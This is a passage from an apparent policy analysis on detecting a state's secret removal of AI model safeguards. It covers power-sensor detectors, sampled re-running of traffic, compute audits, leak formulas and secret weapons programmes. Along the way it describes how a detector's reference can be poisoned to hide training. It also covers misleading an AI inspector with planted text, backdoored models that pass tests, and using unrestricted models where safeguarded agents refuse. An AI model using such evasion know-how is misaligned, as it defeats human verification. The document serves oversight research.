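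Earlier detectors learned from labelled examples of training. Kimpson reports that Gargiulo and Kulp reached 97% accuracy this way and that Rahman and Tajdari reached 98%. But the detection rate of Rahman and Tajdari's program fell to 43% against one disguise missing from its examples.

Kimpson trained the detector only on recordings of permitted work, in which the chip sat idle, read prompts or generated answers. An agreement could require a state to declare every kind of work its chips do, and anything that didn't resemble the declared work would then be suspicious. The detector divided each recording into five-second windows, described the shape of the signal in each window with 25 numbers, and scored how unusual the window was. Kimpson used separate recordings of permitted work to decide how high a score should count as suspicious.

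The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, whether or not the training was disguised. Kimpson then ran it as a continuous monitor on another day's recordings, set to raise an alarm whenever three of five successive windows looked suspicious. These recordings contained 188 complete episodes of hidden training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes. The monitor caught all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

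The results are strong, but the test was small. Kimpson used one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, about 1/600 as many as the model in the worked example of removing safeguards. The chip was idle for nearly all of the 8.8 hours and ran declared inference for less than half an hour, so false alarms on a busy chip could still be as frequent as six an hour. Nobody adapted the disguises to beat this detector, and Kimpson did not test the disguise that had caused earlier detectors the most trouble.

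Still, Kimpson's training runs were fine-tuning runs, and a state would probably also use fine-tuning to remove safeguards. In the worked example, this takes an eight-chip server 16 hours. If the state had declared that the server was answering questions, monitors with a sensor on each chip would know almost immediately that something was wrong, provided the detector works as well on larger models.

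A single meter for the whole data centre would be simpler to install but much less useful here. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested a detector that looks for the regular power fluctuations of training in simulated data. The best evasion they found escaped detection for a day in only about one run in seven, and it needed 93% more computation. That would be a heavy burden for a developer training a frontier model, but a state removing safeguards would need only about 240 chip-hours instead of 125. One server also adds only about 0.01% to the power draw of a 100-megawatt data centre.

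### When the reference recording is wrong

The detector depends on recordings of permitted work, which Kimpson calls the reference. Monitors have to make these recordings on the state's own chips while the state controls what the chips are doing.

An honest mistake in the reference is easy to notice. When Kimpson left idle time out of it, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle.

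If the state secretly trains a model while the monitors are recording, the detector may treat training as normal, and the monitors may not notice. Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the half-hour or so of recordings that set the alarm threshold. The detector then missed one of the hidden training runs completely and raised no extra false alarms that might have revealed the fault. It also missed ordinary fine-tuning altogether once training made up 7% of the recordings it learned from.

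Monitors can check for silent failures by running known training on the chip and seeing whether the detector flags it. In one of the silent failures, the detector flagged only 0.17% of such training, so the check would have exposed the fault. But after Kimpson added the 90 seconds, the detector missed the hidden run while still flagging more than 99% of ordinary training, so it would have passed the same check.

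Kimpson recommends that monitors watch the recordings being made and test the detector with training that looks as much like permitted work as possible. They should also record over several days, because a reference from a single day wrongly flagged 29% of the same permitted work on other days. Similarly, the hard part of checking nuclear warheads against a template is showing that the template is genuine.

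A state might not need to corrupt anything. A defence ministry that uses AI seriously will want to fine-tune models for its own purposes, and could reasonably declare fine-tuning as permitted work. The reference would then have to include fine-tuning. Kimpson did not test this case, but the results suggest that the detector would classify the removal of safeguards as permitted fine-tuning.

### Re-running a random sample

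In 2026, MIRI published Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a design that would let monitors check individual pieces of work done on a state's chips without seeing the state's secrets. The design assumes two hostile states that have the world's best hackers and don't trust chips made by each other.

1. Engineers put network taps on the links in and out of each group of AI servers. The taps copy everything that passes, including prompts and answers.
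2. The taps calculate hashes of this traffic and send only the hashes to the monitors. The state receives the same hashes, so it can check that the taps are leaking nothing else.
3. The state keeps the original traffic, or a way to reproduce it exactly, along with a list of what each part was, such as an answer from a particular model.
4. At any later time, the monitors can choose some of the hashes at random. The state must then feed the matching traffic into a sealed set of computers inside its own data centre. If the traffic is missing or doesn't match its hash, the state has failed the check.
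5. The sealed set contains at least three separate systems: one that the state trusts, one that the monitors trust and one that a third party trusts. Each re-runs the declared work and compares the result with the recorded one.
6. Software on each system checks whether the work followed the rules, for instance whether the model was on an approved list.
7. If the systems agree, they release a very short verdict to both sides. After a violation, this might be only the hashes of the suspicious traffic.

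This could detect an unrestricted model in use. If the state ran an altered model while claiming to run the approved original, the sealed computers would get different results when they re-ran the original. But the two models might give the same answer to a harmless question, so Cankaya suggests also recording some of the model's internal calculations.

The taps would pick up less of the alteration itself. An eight-chip server can fine-tune a model without sending anything to other servers, so the only traffic might be the training examples going in and perhaps the new weights coming out.

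Random sampling is powerful because a modest number of checks can catch a small amount of cheating. If a share *p* of the records is false and monitors check *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With 3,000 checks, monitors have a 95% chance of catching a state that falsifies one record in a thousand, whether it has ten thousand chips or a million.

Cankaya uses the example of 200,000 chips that handle about 17 billion requests a day. The table below shows the formula's results for three secret activities on those chips, assuming that the chips are H100s and that the state disguises the secret work as ordinary requests.

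| Secret activity in one day | Share of the day's work | Checks for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the messages of 100 million people, using about 600 chips | 0.3% | 1,000 |
| Removing one model's safeguards, using 125 chip-hours | 0.0026% | 115,000 |
| Answering 10,000 requests from a team of hackers | 0.00006% | 5 million |

Even five million checks would cover only about one request in 3,400, so monitors could probably re-run that many. Cankaya also discusses zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that would let the state prove, without revealing the weights, that it had run a particular model. These proofs would make the sealed computers unnecessary, but they take a lot of computation. Generating about 108,000 a day would occupy 1,000 chips, even for a model with only 13 billion parameters.

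The formula also assumes that the secret work appears somewhere in the records and that a check always recognises a false record. A state could instead record the chips as idle, which would leave nothing to re-run. Current sensors like Kimpson's would defend well against this, because a chip that is training a model doesn't look idle.

Much of Cankaya's system does not exist yet. Stock exchanges already tap and record their network traffic, but Cankaya knows of no commercial device that hashes it at full speed with the simple hardware the design requires. Nobody has built a hardwired version of the filter that would strip hidden messages from the traffic. The software for repeating a model's calculations exactly is a proof of concept that nobody has optimised for speed. Engineers also have to show that they can cheaply stop servers from sending data by radio or through power lines, and work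 out how to install the equipment securely. Even then, the two states would need to agree how to decide whether a mismatch was cheating or a fault.

Harack and colleagues think that states could verify rules on AI data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, which would mean installing purpose-built hardware and setting up a data centre that both sides had checked. *AViD Workshop 2026* is also optimistic about the direction of research, but many of the methods it covers are not ready for use at scale, and it leaves checks on training to future work. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, writes in the overview *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that if states agreed to pause training today, they would probably have to shut data centres down. A defence ministry is unlikely to accept shutting down its classified servers.

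### A margin of 6%

Auditors could start sooner with simpler methods. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log all the work on their chips, sort it into categories and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the figures. In one of their examples, 64% of a company's computing power goes to research that makes models more capable and 19% to serving customers. Dean and Larsen want companies to slow AI development by moving chips from this research to other uses.

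Dean and Larsen argue that a basic version of this scheme would be too easy to cheat, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6% of computing use, "even under significant adversarial pressure". In a post announcing the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) say they published quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail. Their estimate is for companies, and a state with its own secrecy laws would probably be harder to audit.

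An error of 6% might be acceptable for slowing research. If the rules capped it at 15% of computing power and a company cheated its way to 21%, it would still be doing far less than 64%. Removing safeguards is a different matter, because the work is so small. On a cluster of 100,000 H100s over two weeks, or 336 hours, the arithmetic is:

- 6% of 100,000 chips = 6,000 chips
- 6,000 chips × 336 hours = about 2 million chip-hours
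- 2 million chip-hours ÷ 125 chip-hours per run = about 16,000 runs

A state might hide both the making of an unrestricted model and its heaviest use within the auditors' margin of error. It only has to remove the safeguards once, and auditors would need to reduce their error about 16,000-fold before that run stood out in the totals. The 6,000 chips within the margin could also process the messages of about a billion people, at the 1,000 tokens per person per day assumed for mass surveillance.

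Auditors would look at more than totals. The proposed log includes the code and datasets for each research job, so an auditor who opened the right entry might see what the job was for. But that entry would be hard to find. Companies would publish descriptions of perhaps 30 research projects, chosen at random from those they say do not make models more capable. Large projects would be more likely to be chosen, so a 125-hour job would almost never appear. The log would also leave out conversations with customers who had asked the company not to keep their data, and a defence ministry would probably be one of them.

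Dean and Larsen are particularly worried that companies will use computing power outside their own logs or miscategorize research. Re-running a random sample of jobs would not solve either problem, because it can confirm that a job ran as logged but not what it was for.

### Telling one fine-tuning run from another

Training and inference are different computations, so monitors can in principle tell them apart by physical measurement. But removing a model's safeguards can involve the same software, number of steps, power draw and amount of network traffic as teaching it to summarise tax law, with only the training examples differing. Monitors would have to read those examples or test the finished model to learn the purpose of a run.

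Reading the training examples would expose the most obvious cases, such as thousands of requests for help with a biological weapon, each paired with a helpful answer. But a defence ministry has legitimate reasons to train a model on material about weapons and hacking, so finding such material wouldn't settle the question. Harmless examples wouldn't settle it either, since ordinary fine-tuning can weaken safeguards by accident. And a state that edited the weights directly to stop the model from refusing requests might leave no training examples.

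Testing the finished model is more reliable, because examiners can ask it for things it ought to refuse. The two sides would first have to agree on what those things were, which is not easy for a model that helps plan air strikes. Cankaya points out that software can check whether a model is on an approved list, but that someone has to judge whether a new model belongs there.

A list of approved models would spare monitors from investigating every run, and *AViD Workshop 2026* describes it as feasible with current methods to prove which version of a model is running. But each time the ministry fine-tuned a model, it would need approval for the new version, and the monitors would have to test that version before approving it.

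In theory, the state could allow these tests without showing its rivals anything important. Cankaya describes a system in which an AI inspector reads private files and can answer only true, false, unsure or error. At the AViD workshop, Koen van der Veen of OpenMined presented ways to audit a model without the developer handing it over or the auditor revealing the test questions. Monitors might then learn only that a military model still refuses the requests it should.

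But the state could plant text in its files to mislead an AI inspector, or train a model that behaves well in tests and obeys anyone who knows a password. Cankaya lists both as unsolved problems. The sealed computers, built by the state's rival, would also have to process the state's weights and classified data. Cankaya warns that even a leak of a few bits could matter, so the state might refuse.

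If the state did agree, its own citizens might not learn the result, because in Cankaya's design the verdict goes only to the state and the monitors. Dean and Larsen propose publishing audits and legally penalizing companies for false reports. For a secret government project, however, the government would be responsible for the report and for punishing any lies in it.

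## What insiders and past secret programmes show

An engineer who helped remove a model's safeguards could reveal that work, which satellites, chip records and power sensors would all miss. Insiders are therefore the main threat to a small project's secrecy, and even people who expect such projects to stay hidden mostly accept this. The disagreement is about how likely insiders are to talk. The evidence comes from a simple mathematical model of leaks and from the history of secret weapons programmes.

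### A formula for leaks

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how long a group can keep a secret. Grimes, a physicist, wanted to show that nobody could have faked the moon landings or hidden a cure for cancer for long. The formula gives the probability *L* that the secret has come out after *t* years:

L = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

Here *N* is the number of people who know the secret, and *p* is each person's chance of exposing it in a given year, deliberately or by accident. The chance that nobody exposes it that year is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that somebody does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes treats this as a constant yearly rate, and the exponential converts it into a probability of exposure over several years.

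To estimate *p*, Grimes used three American secrets that had come out. Edward Snowden, a contractor, exposed the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme after about six years. The Public Health Service withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis at Tuskegee for 25 years. The FBI's laboratory ignored warnings about its flawed forensic methods for six years. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did, and that 30,000 people knew about PRISM, 6,700 about Tuskegee and 500 about the FBI's methods. These figures give a *p* of about 4 in a million per person per year for PRISM and Tuskegee, and 245 in a million for the FBI.

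The table shows what the formula implies for a five-year secret at the lowest and highest of these rates.

| People who know | Chance of exposure at the lowest rate | Chance of exposure at the highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02% | 1.2% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| 5,000 | 9.6% | 97% |
| 100,000 | 81% | 99% |

A team of 50 would probably keep its secret for five years at either rate. With 5,000 people, whether the secret lasts that long depends almost entirely on which rate is right.

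### Problems with the formula

The original paper contained a mathematical error. It included curves for groups that shrink as members die, and these showed the chance of exposure falling over time. That is impossible, because nobody can undo an exposure. nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a comment on the journal's website, compared the curves to a medical study in which dead patients come back to life. In a *Correction* (2016), Grimes replaced the constant rate with an integral that adds up the risk as the group changes:

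L = 1 − exp(−∫(1 − (1 − p)^N(s)) ds), taken from s = 0 to s = t

For a group of constant size, the two formulas are identical, so the results above stand. Grimes used the corrected version in a later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*. The corrected version is the right one for a project with staff turnover, because people who leave still know the secret. If a team of 50 replaced ten members a year, 100 people would know after five years. At the lowest rate, this turnover would raise the chance of exposure from 0.1% to only about 0.15%.

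The formula also allows for at most one exposure a year, so even a million conspirators would have a 63% chance of exposure in the first year. This limit makes little difference for small teams. For 100,000 people over five years, treating each person's risk as independent would raise the chance of exposure from 81% to 87%.

The estimates of *p* are a much bigger problem. Another commenter in the same discussion pointed out that there are only three, and that one is more than 50 times as large as the others. The counts of people who knew each secret are also very rough. For PRISM, Grimes counted the agency's entire staff, most of whom probably knew nothing about it. If only 1,000 people knew, *p* would be 30 times higher. The Tuskegee study was barely a secret, since its doctors published results in medical journals.

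All three secrets came out, which makes leaks look more likely than they are. Grimes acknowledges this but thinks the inflated staff numbers more than make up for it. That may be true for a claim about hundreds of thousands of scientists, but it is harder to be confident about a dozen engineers whom a government has chosen for their discretion. Grimes accepts that *p* probably varies a great deal from one secret to another.

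The formula also leaves out secrets that reach a foreign spy agency but not the public. During the Second World War, two physicists on the Manhattan Project, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, separately gave Soviet intelligence the design of the plutonium bomb. Hall had approached the Soviets himself. Most Americans first heard of the project in August 1945, after the bombing of Hiroshima. The secret had held until then by Grimes's definition, but the Soviet government had known about the project for years.

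Spy agencies also seek out insiders rather than waiting for one to have doubts. They look for people with access, money troubles or grievances, so a small team with one promising recruit may be at more risk of exposure than a large team with none. Nobody has a good estimate of how often this works, because when it does, both the agency and the state it spied on usually keep quiet.

### Five secret weapons programmes

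Weapons programmes are a better guide to how determined states behave than the scandals Grimes used. In the table below, "knew" means had good evidence, not just suspicions, and most dates are approximate.

| Programme | Size | Years until a foreign service knew | Years until the public knew | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons, from 1972 | 25,000 to more than 40,000 staff | 17 | 20 | A defector, then a new government's admission |
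| Iraq's nuclear weapons work, from 1981 | Several thousand staff | 10 | 10 | Defeat in war, a defector and inspectors |
| Syria's reactor, from 2001 | One reactor; staff numbers unknown | 6 | 7 | Photographs reportedly copied from an official's computer |
| Iran's enrichment sites at Natanz (from 2000) and Fordow (from 2006) | Room for about 50,000 and 3,000 centrifuges | 2 or less; 3 or less | 2; 3 | Foreign intelligence and an exile group |
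| South Africa's bombs, from 1974 | A few hundred staff on the weapons; six bombs | 3 for the test site; unclear for the bombs | 19 | A Soviet satellite, then the president's announcement |

Large sites were discovered fastest. Iran had researched enrichment since 1985 without the public finding out, but the enrichment halls at Natanz became public knowledge within about two years of the start of construction. Fordow, a smaller site inside a mountain, took about three years to become public. A Soviet satellite spotted South Africa's nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert in 1977, but the country's bombs were only suspected until President F. W. de Klerk announced in 1993 that it had built and dismantled them.

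Technical evidence may be inconclusive without information from an insider, as it was with Syria's reactor. American analysts had noticed the building in satellite images but couldn't tell what was inside because the Syrians had disguised it. According to press accounts, Israeli agents identified it as a reactor in 2007 by copying photographs of the interior from the computer of a Syrian official, who had not meant to reveal anything.

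International inspectors regularly visited the nuclear sites that Iraq had declared, but *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) notes that these inspections largely missed the secret programme until 1991. Inspectors uncovered much more after the Gulf War, when Iraq could no longer refuse them and a defector had described equipment that Western agencies had overlooked.

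### How the Soviet Union hid a programme of thousands

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the best evidence that a determined state can keep even an enormous programme secret. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates its expansion to about 1972, the year the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons. Because the programme was illegal, the authorities classified it even more highly than their nuclear work. *Biological Weapons*, a page by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), puts its staff at 25,000 to 32,000, while another FAS page cites an estimate of more than 40,000 at 47 or more sites.

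If 40,000 people had all known the secret, Grimes's formula would give it a better than even chance of coming out within five years, and a 92% chance within 17, even at the lowest leak rate. But most of them did not know. *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* (Zilinskas, 2006) explains that the government gave every secret activity a "legend", or cover story, that presented it as peaceful or defensive. A laboratory growing a dangerous virus might claim to be working on a vaccine.

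At one virus institute, only 30 of the 4,200 staff had the clearance to know that the work was offensive. If the proportion was the same across the programme, fewer than 300 people knew officially, and the chance of exposure over 17 years drops from 92% to about 2%. The 2% figure is probably too low, because many scientists must have guessed what they were working on. KGB officers gave them a reason to keep quiet by telling them in briefings that the United States was doing the same. A government with a secret AI model could tell its engineers something similar about its rivals, which might be true.

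In 1979, an anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but Western governments suspected a biological weapons programme. In 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the programme's institutes, asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris. According to FAS, he revealed that the programme was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated. A second senior scientist, Ken Alibek, fled to the United States in 1992. In *Biohazard*, he claims to have given American officials their first comprehensive picture of the programme.

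Both men had worked for Biopreparat, the part of the programme that posed as a civilian drug company. The larger part belonged to the Ministry of Defence. Zilinskas wrote in 2006 that nobody from the ministry had spoken truthfully about that work, and reported in 2016 that its officers had still said nothing except to deny it, even though the state that employed them had collapsed. A secret AI project would probably recruit people more like these officers than like Pasechnik.

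The British and American governments did not publish what Pasechnik told them. They confronted Soviet leaders privately in May 1990 and asked to settle the matter without publicity, partly because they did not want to weaken Mikhail Gorbachev. Soviet citizens, including those who lived near the laboratories, got official confirmation only when President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992. A British newspaper published Pasechnik's story in 1994.

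The Soviet government may also have known much more about South Africa's nuclear bombs than the South African public did, because Dieter Gerhardt, a senior South African naval officer, spied for Moscow until his arrest in 1983.

### The programmes missing from the table

The table can include only known programmes. If others stayed secret, the true average time to detection is longer than the table's average by an unknown amount.

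Some of these discoveries also depended heavily on luck. Iraq might have kept its programme secret for longer if it had not invaded Kuwait. South Africa's government confirmed its bombs after destroying them, though it could have kept denying that they had ever existed. The Soviet admission came from a new government with less reason to protect the old one's reputation. Without these events, three of the five figures in the column for public knowledge would probably be higher.

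But another programme on the scale of the Soviet one would probably have left some trace by now. Over the past 40 years, many governments have fallen, archives have opened, and thousands of former weapons scientists have retired or moved abroad. A group of 20 people who worked on something for a year and then returned to their old jobs could more easily have gone unnoticed, and there is very little historical evidence of how many such groups there have been.

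### Iraq in 2003

Insiders can also report programmes that do not exist. In 1999, Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer, sought asylum in Germany. He told German intelligence that he had helped build mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The Germans passed his claims to the United States under the code name "Curveball", but did not let American intelligence officers question him. In February 2003, Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, described the laboratories to the UN Security Council. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq the next month. They found no such laboratories and no stockpiles, and in 2011 Janabi admitted that he had lied.

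His story was only part of the case for war. American analysts also decided that aluminium tubes bought for rockets were probably meant for enriching uranium. The failure of 1991 made these mistakes easier to make, because agencies that had missed a large Iraqi programme were inclined to assume that Iraq was hiding another. UN inspectors returned in November 2002 and found no evidence of one, but this did not persuade people who already expected Iraq to deceive them.

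A false story about a secret AI model would be easier to invent than Janabi's, because he had to describe machinery and buildings that someone could look for. A person who claims that a ministry runs an unrestricted model on an ordinary server needs to make up very little, and anyone can fake a transcript in which a model never refuses. Mulligan (2026), in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, warns that language models will help fabricators in general. An informant could give a model the names of colleagues, the structure of an office and earlier reports, and get a steady supply of plausible intelligence to sell.

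This makes a copy of the altered model, or testimony from two people who don't know each other, much more valuable than one person's account. It also gives the accused state an easy defence, as any government since 2003 can dismiss a defector by citing Curveball.

### How an AI project differs

All five programmes in the table had to produce material for a nuclear or biological weapon, or prepare to do so. Iraq, Iran and South Africa needed enriched uranium, the Soviet Union needed factories full of fermenters, and Syria's reactor was apparently meant to make plutonium. Allison and Herzog explain that monitors have long concentrated on the production of nuclear material because the last stage, building the weapon itself, can be done in small laboratories and is hard to observe.

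Removing a model's safeguards resembles that last stage, because the expensive part, training the model, has already happened, often openly and in another country. A state that downloads a published model is like a government that has found enough enriched uranium for several bombs and only has to assemble the weapon. The nuclear record would then be a poor guide to how soon anyone would notice, because most of the discoveries came from the stage that the AI project skips.

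Working quickly gives the state only a limited advantage. The alteration may take a day, but its engineers will remember it for life, so the state has to keep them quiet for as long as exposure would be embarrassing. On Grimes's figures, the chance that at least one of ten people exposes a secret within 30 years is about 0.1% at the lowest leak rate and 7% at the highest.

Foreign agencies would also have trouble deciding whom to watch. The draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimates that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff. It cites the head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, who thought there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge computing budget to develop a frontier model. An intelligence service could keep track of 150 people and perhaps even 5,000, but fine-tuning a finished model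 is a far more common skill. The treaty puts the number of people with basic technical knowledge of AI in the millions or tens of millions.

The secret surveillance of Americans after the September 11 attacks may be a better comparison than a weapons programme, because it depended on computers and access to data rather than on conspicuous factories. The National Security Agency began wiretapping without warrants in October 2001. In 2004, Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer, called The New York Times about it from a public telephone. Officials asked the newspaper not to publish, and it held the story for about a year before printing it in December 2005. The programme had gone unreported for four years, and PRISM, a later surveillance programme, went unreported for about six. People with security clearances revealed both programmes, which satellites could not have detected.

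But those programmes involved large bureaucracies and lawyers from several agencies. An AI project can involve far fewer people, and automation is reducing the number further. AI agents already write much of the leading developers' code and do a growing share of their research. Scher points out that AI systems are easy to copy and considerably harder to detect than human researchers. One engineer could have agents prepare the training examples, run the fine-tuning, test the resulting model and write the software that connects it to a surveillance system. Agents with safeguards might refuse some of this work, but the engineer could use a model whose safeguards had been removed for those parts.

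Automation could reduce the risk of exposure even more once the model is in use. If a secret police force replaced 5,000 people reading messages by hand with a model and 50 supervisors, the chance of exposure in five years would fall from 9.6% to 0.1% at Grimes's lowest rate, and from 97% to 5.9% at the highest.

A secret project would still need people to authorise it, provide the weights and machines, and act on what the model produces. These people are likely to be officials rather than AI researchers, and they may understand only that a new system is unusually cooperative. A cover story could keep many of them from realising they had anything to report, as happened with the Soviet scientists who believed they were making vaccines.

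### What a source stands to gain or lose

A potential source needs to know who will listen, what the law protects and where they can live afterwards. Most existing law was written with companies in mind.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, bars large AI developers from punishing certain employees, mainly those whose job is to deal with safety risks, for reporting serious dangers to the state's attorney general or to federal authorities. But its definition of a catastrophic risk excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government. An engineer who reported that the company was supplying the Pentagon with a model that never refuses requests might therefore not be protected.

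EU law has a similar gap. Its general whistleblower protections cover people who report breaches of the AI Act, but the Act exempts purely military systems, so building an unrestricted one would not breach it.

Company staff also face pressure to stay quiet. In 2024, after journalists reported the terms, OpenAI released former employees from agreements under which they could lose their shares for criticising the company. But an employee who breaks a contract with a private company mostly risks money and a career, while someone with a security clearance who leaks secrets risks prison.

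A 1998 law allows American intelligence staff to take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general and then to the intelligence committees of Congress. The term covers abuses and violations of law, but not differences of opinion about public policy. If no law forbids the model, officials could call an employee's complaint a policy disagreement. Going to a newspaper is much more dangerous, since the Espionage Act carries up to ten years in prison per offence and courts have generally refused to let defendants argue that a disclosure served the public. Britain's Official Secrets Act has no public-interest defence either, and China can punish espionage with death.

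These penalties can outlast the programme. Zilinskas notes that anyone who reveals details of secret work from before 1992 can still go to prison under Russian law.

Financial rewards for informants would be hard to adapt to a state's own project. The American securities regulator pays informants out of the penalties it collects, but a government would not fine itself for building a secret model. The money would have to come from a treaty organisation or a foreign state, and an engineer who accepted it would look like a spy to any court at home. Some people might not mind, but others would warn their fellow citizens and yet refuse to help a rival power, and a cash offer from abroad could stop them from reporting at all.

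The draft treaty on superintelligence has the most complete protections for whistleblowers. It would cover employees, contractors, officials, suppliers, and relatives put at risk by a disclosure. Parties would have to offer them asylum and safe-conduct documents, accept anonymous reports, and treat any non-disclosure agreement as void if it prevented a report. Retaliating against a source or revealing their identity without authorisation would violate the treaty. According to the commentary, nuclear treaties have nothing comparable, and an informant who helps nuclear inspectors depends on domestic law for protection.

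Even these provisions might not protect someone who reported an unrestricted model. They cover reports of treaty violations and of activities that pose a serious risk of human extinction. Removing a model's safeguards takes too little computing to exceed the treaty's limits, so to be protected, the source would also need to know about something else, such as hidden chips or a false declaration. Negotiators could close this gap by extending the provisions to reports of altered models.

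Asylum is useful only to people who can leave. Pasechnik could defect because the Soviet authorities had let him travel to France. A careful state would keep its few engineers at home, or let them travel only while their families stayed behind. Those engineers could still report anonymously, but an anonymous claim without documents would be easy to ignore.

### Human sources as technical signals weaken

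Thomas Mulligan, a RAND researcher who used to recruit and run agents for the CIA, thinks AI will make human sources more important. Satellite images and data analysis that once gave rich countries an advantage are becoming cheap enough for everyone. AI can also fill other sources of intelligence with noise. Mulligan imagines a state that hides its real telephone calls among ten times as many fake ones. Eavesdroppers would hear all of them, but might need an insider to tell them which were real.

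Human sources are well suited to detecting an altered model. Mulligan lists information on computers with no outside connection among the things that only a human source may be able to obtain, and classified networks are often isolated in this way. An insider can also explain ambiguous documents, such as the contract records in which the Pentagon asked for a model with minimal refusals. Some AI workers may be unusually open to an approach because they have mixed feelings about what they are building.

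The same technology makes it harder to meet sources. Cameras can record an intelligence officer's movements for months, and AI can then search the recordings for anyone who is repeatedly nearby. Mulligan thinks the old methods can survive if officers take more care. For example, a spy can pass on a memory card by hiding it in a paper cup and dropping the cup in the street, because a security service can't investigate everyone who does that. But it can check every cup dropped by a known spy, so officers nobody suspects of spying become more valuable.

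Journalists and legislators have no such training, and usually neither do the people who contact them. A state with an unrestricted model could also use it to search the messages of everyone who worked on it for signs of doubt. The model would then help keep the project secret, mostly from the citizens with the strongest interest in knowing about it.

Mulligan concedes that human intelligence becomes less valuable overall as fewer people have access to the information. In a very small project, each source would be worth a great deal to an outsider but would also take a greater risk. Investigators may never find out who was responsible for a leak from an institute of 4,200 people, but they could question every member of a team of ten.

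## Whether several weak signals add up to a strong one

A foreign spy, a satellite analyst and a worried engineer might each have only a small chance of exposing a secret AI project, but the state has to evade all of them. Combining their evidence helps less if they tend to miss the same projects or often flag innocent ones.

### Combining small chances

Suppose there are *n* channels of detection, with chances p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ of exposing the project in a given year. If the channels succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of them exposes it is:

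P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Each bracket is the chance that one channel misses the project. Multiplying them gives the chance that every channel misses it.

Nobody has measured how likely each source of evidence is to expose a secret AI project, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose that each year chip records have a 10% chance of exposing the project, satellite images 5%, sensors in data centres 5%, foreign spies 10% and insiders 15%. The combined chance is 38% in one year, more than twice the chance from insiders alone, and 76% over three years.

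But if the state has prepared well enough to cut each chance to 1%, the combined chance is only 5% for one year and 14% for three. So two people can use the same formula and reach opposite conclusions about whether the project would stay secret.

The 38% is the chance that anyone at all finds out, and the public's chance is lower. Foreign spies would probably keep their discovery quiet, and chip records and sensor readings would go to governments or inspectors. Citizens would have to rely on insiders and on satellite images, which private researchers can buy. Together, those two channels would give the public a 19% chance of finding out, even if every insider who talks goes to the press.

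### Channels that fail together

Baker and colleagues call their six layers of monitoring "largely independent", which is fair as a description of the methods. But the formula for combining the layers also requires their results to be independent. In a determined state, the same security service may guard the site, vet the staff and prepare the cover story. If that service is competent, satellites, spies and insiders will all tend to miss the project. Several of them may find it at once if the service is incompetent, but one discovery would have been enough.

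Some channels also fail together for physical reasons. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, aircraft can take much sharper pictures than satellites, but both show only the outside of a building, and analysts look for the same cooling equipment in both. As a site gets smaller, electricity records become less useful at about the same rate as the pictures. A state that shrinks its project from 10,000 chips to 100 therefore weakens all three channels at once.

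Without assuming independence, the combined chance in the example could be anywhere from 15% to 45% for one year. It would be 15% if insiders caught every project that any other channel caught, so that the other four added nothing. It would be 45%, the sum of the five chances, if no two channels ever caught the same project. Something close to this could happen if avoiding one channel made another more likely to catch the project, as when hiding a data centre underwater means hiring outside specialists. If one competent secrecy service runs everything, the true figure is more likely to be below 38% than above it. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that what intelligence agencies could achieve by combining every method is "hard to estimate from public information".

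The state can also choose work that some channels don't cover. If it alters a model on one of its existing classified servers, only spies and insiders could detect the work in the example, with a combined chance of 24% if the two channels are independent. They probably aren't, because a spy's best source is often an insider.

Uncertainty adds up for verifiers too. Baker and colleagues mention that verifiers might accept 90% confidence. If verifiers were 90% sure about each of the four tasks in the scheme, and their doubts were independent, they would be only 66% sure that the state was complying overall. Daley warns that opponents of an agreement can use such remaining uncertainty to demand more assurance.

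### Repeated years and short projects

The 76% figure for three years depends on each year being an independent chance of detection, but most of what hides a project in its first year, including the site, the staff and the cover story, is still there in the second.

Suppose outsiders think the state is equally likely to be careful, with a 5% chance of exposure each year, or careless, with a 71% chance. The average chance of exposure in the first year is 38%. If that chance stayed the same every year, it would add up to 76% over three years and 99% over ten, but in this case the totals are only 56% and 70%. This is because careless projects are usually exposed early, so those that remain hidden are mostly careful ones. If a project is still secret after three years, the chance that the state is careful has risen from 50% to 97%.

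| Assumptions in the illustrative example | One year | Three years |
|---|---|---|
| Independent channels, and each year a fresh chance | 38% | 76% |
| The same, after the state cuts each channel to 1% | 5% | 14% |
| Equal odds of a careful or careless state | 38% | 56% |
| No assumption about channels or years | 15% to 45% | 15% to 100% |

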